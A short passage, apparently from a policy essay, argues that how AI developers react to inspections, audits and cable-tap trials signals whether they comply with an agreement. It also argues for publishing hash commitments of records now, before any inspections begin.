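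How a developer responds to proposals for inspection and monitoring is useful evidence of whether it is complying. A developer that publishes its logs and also offers a data centre for a trial of cable taps has accepted a risk of detection that a cheat would want to avoid, whereas one that publishes its logs but lobbies against audits has not.

Waiting for inspections before keeping any records would also leave inspectors with no reliable history to check. Even someone who shares McGuire's suspicion of Beijing could support hash commitments now. Each is a 64-character string that reveals almost nothing to a rival, and no government is likely to accept it as a substitute for an inspection.
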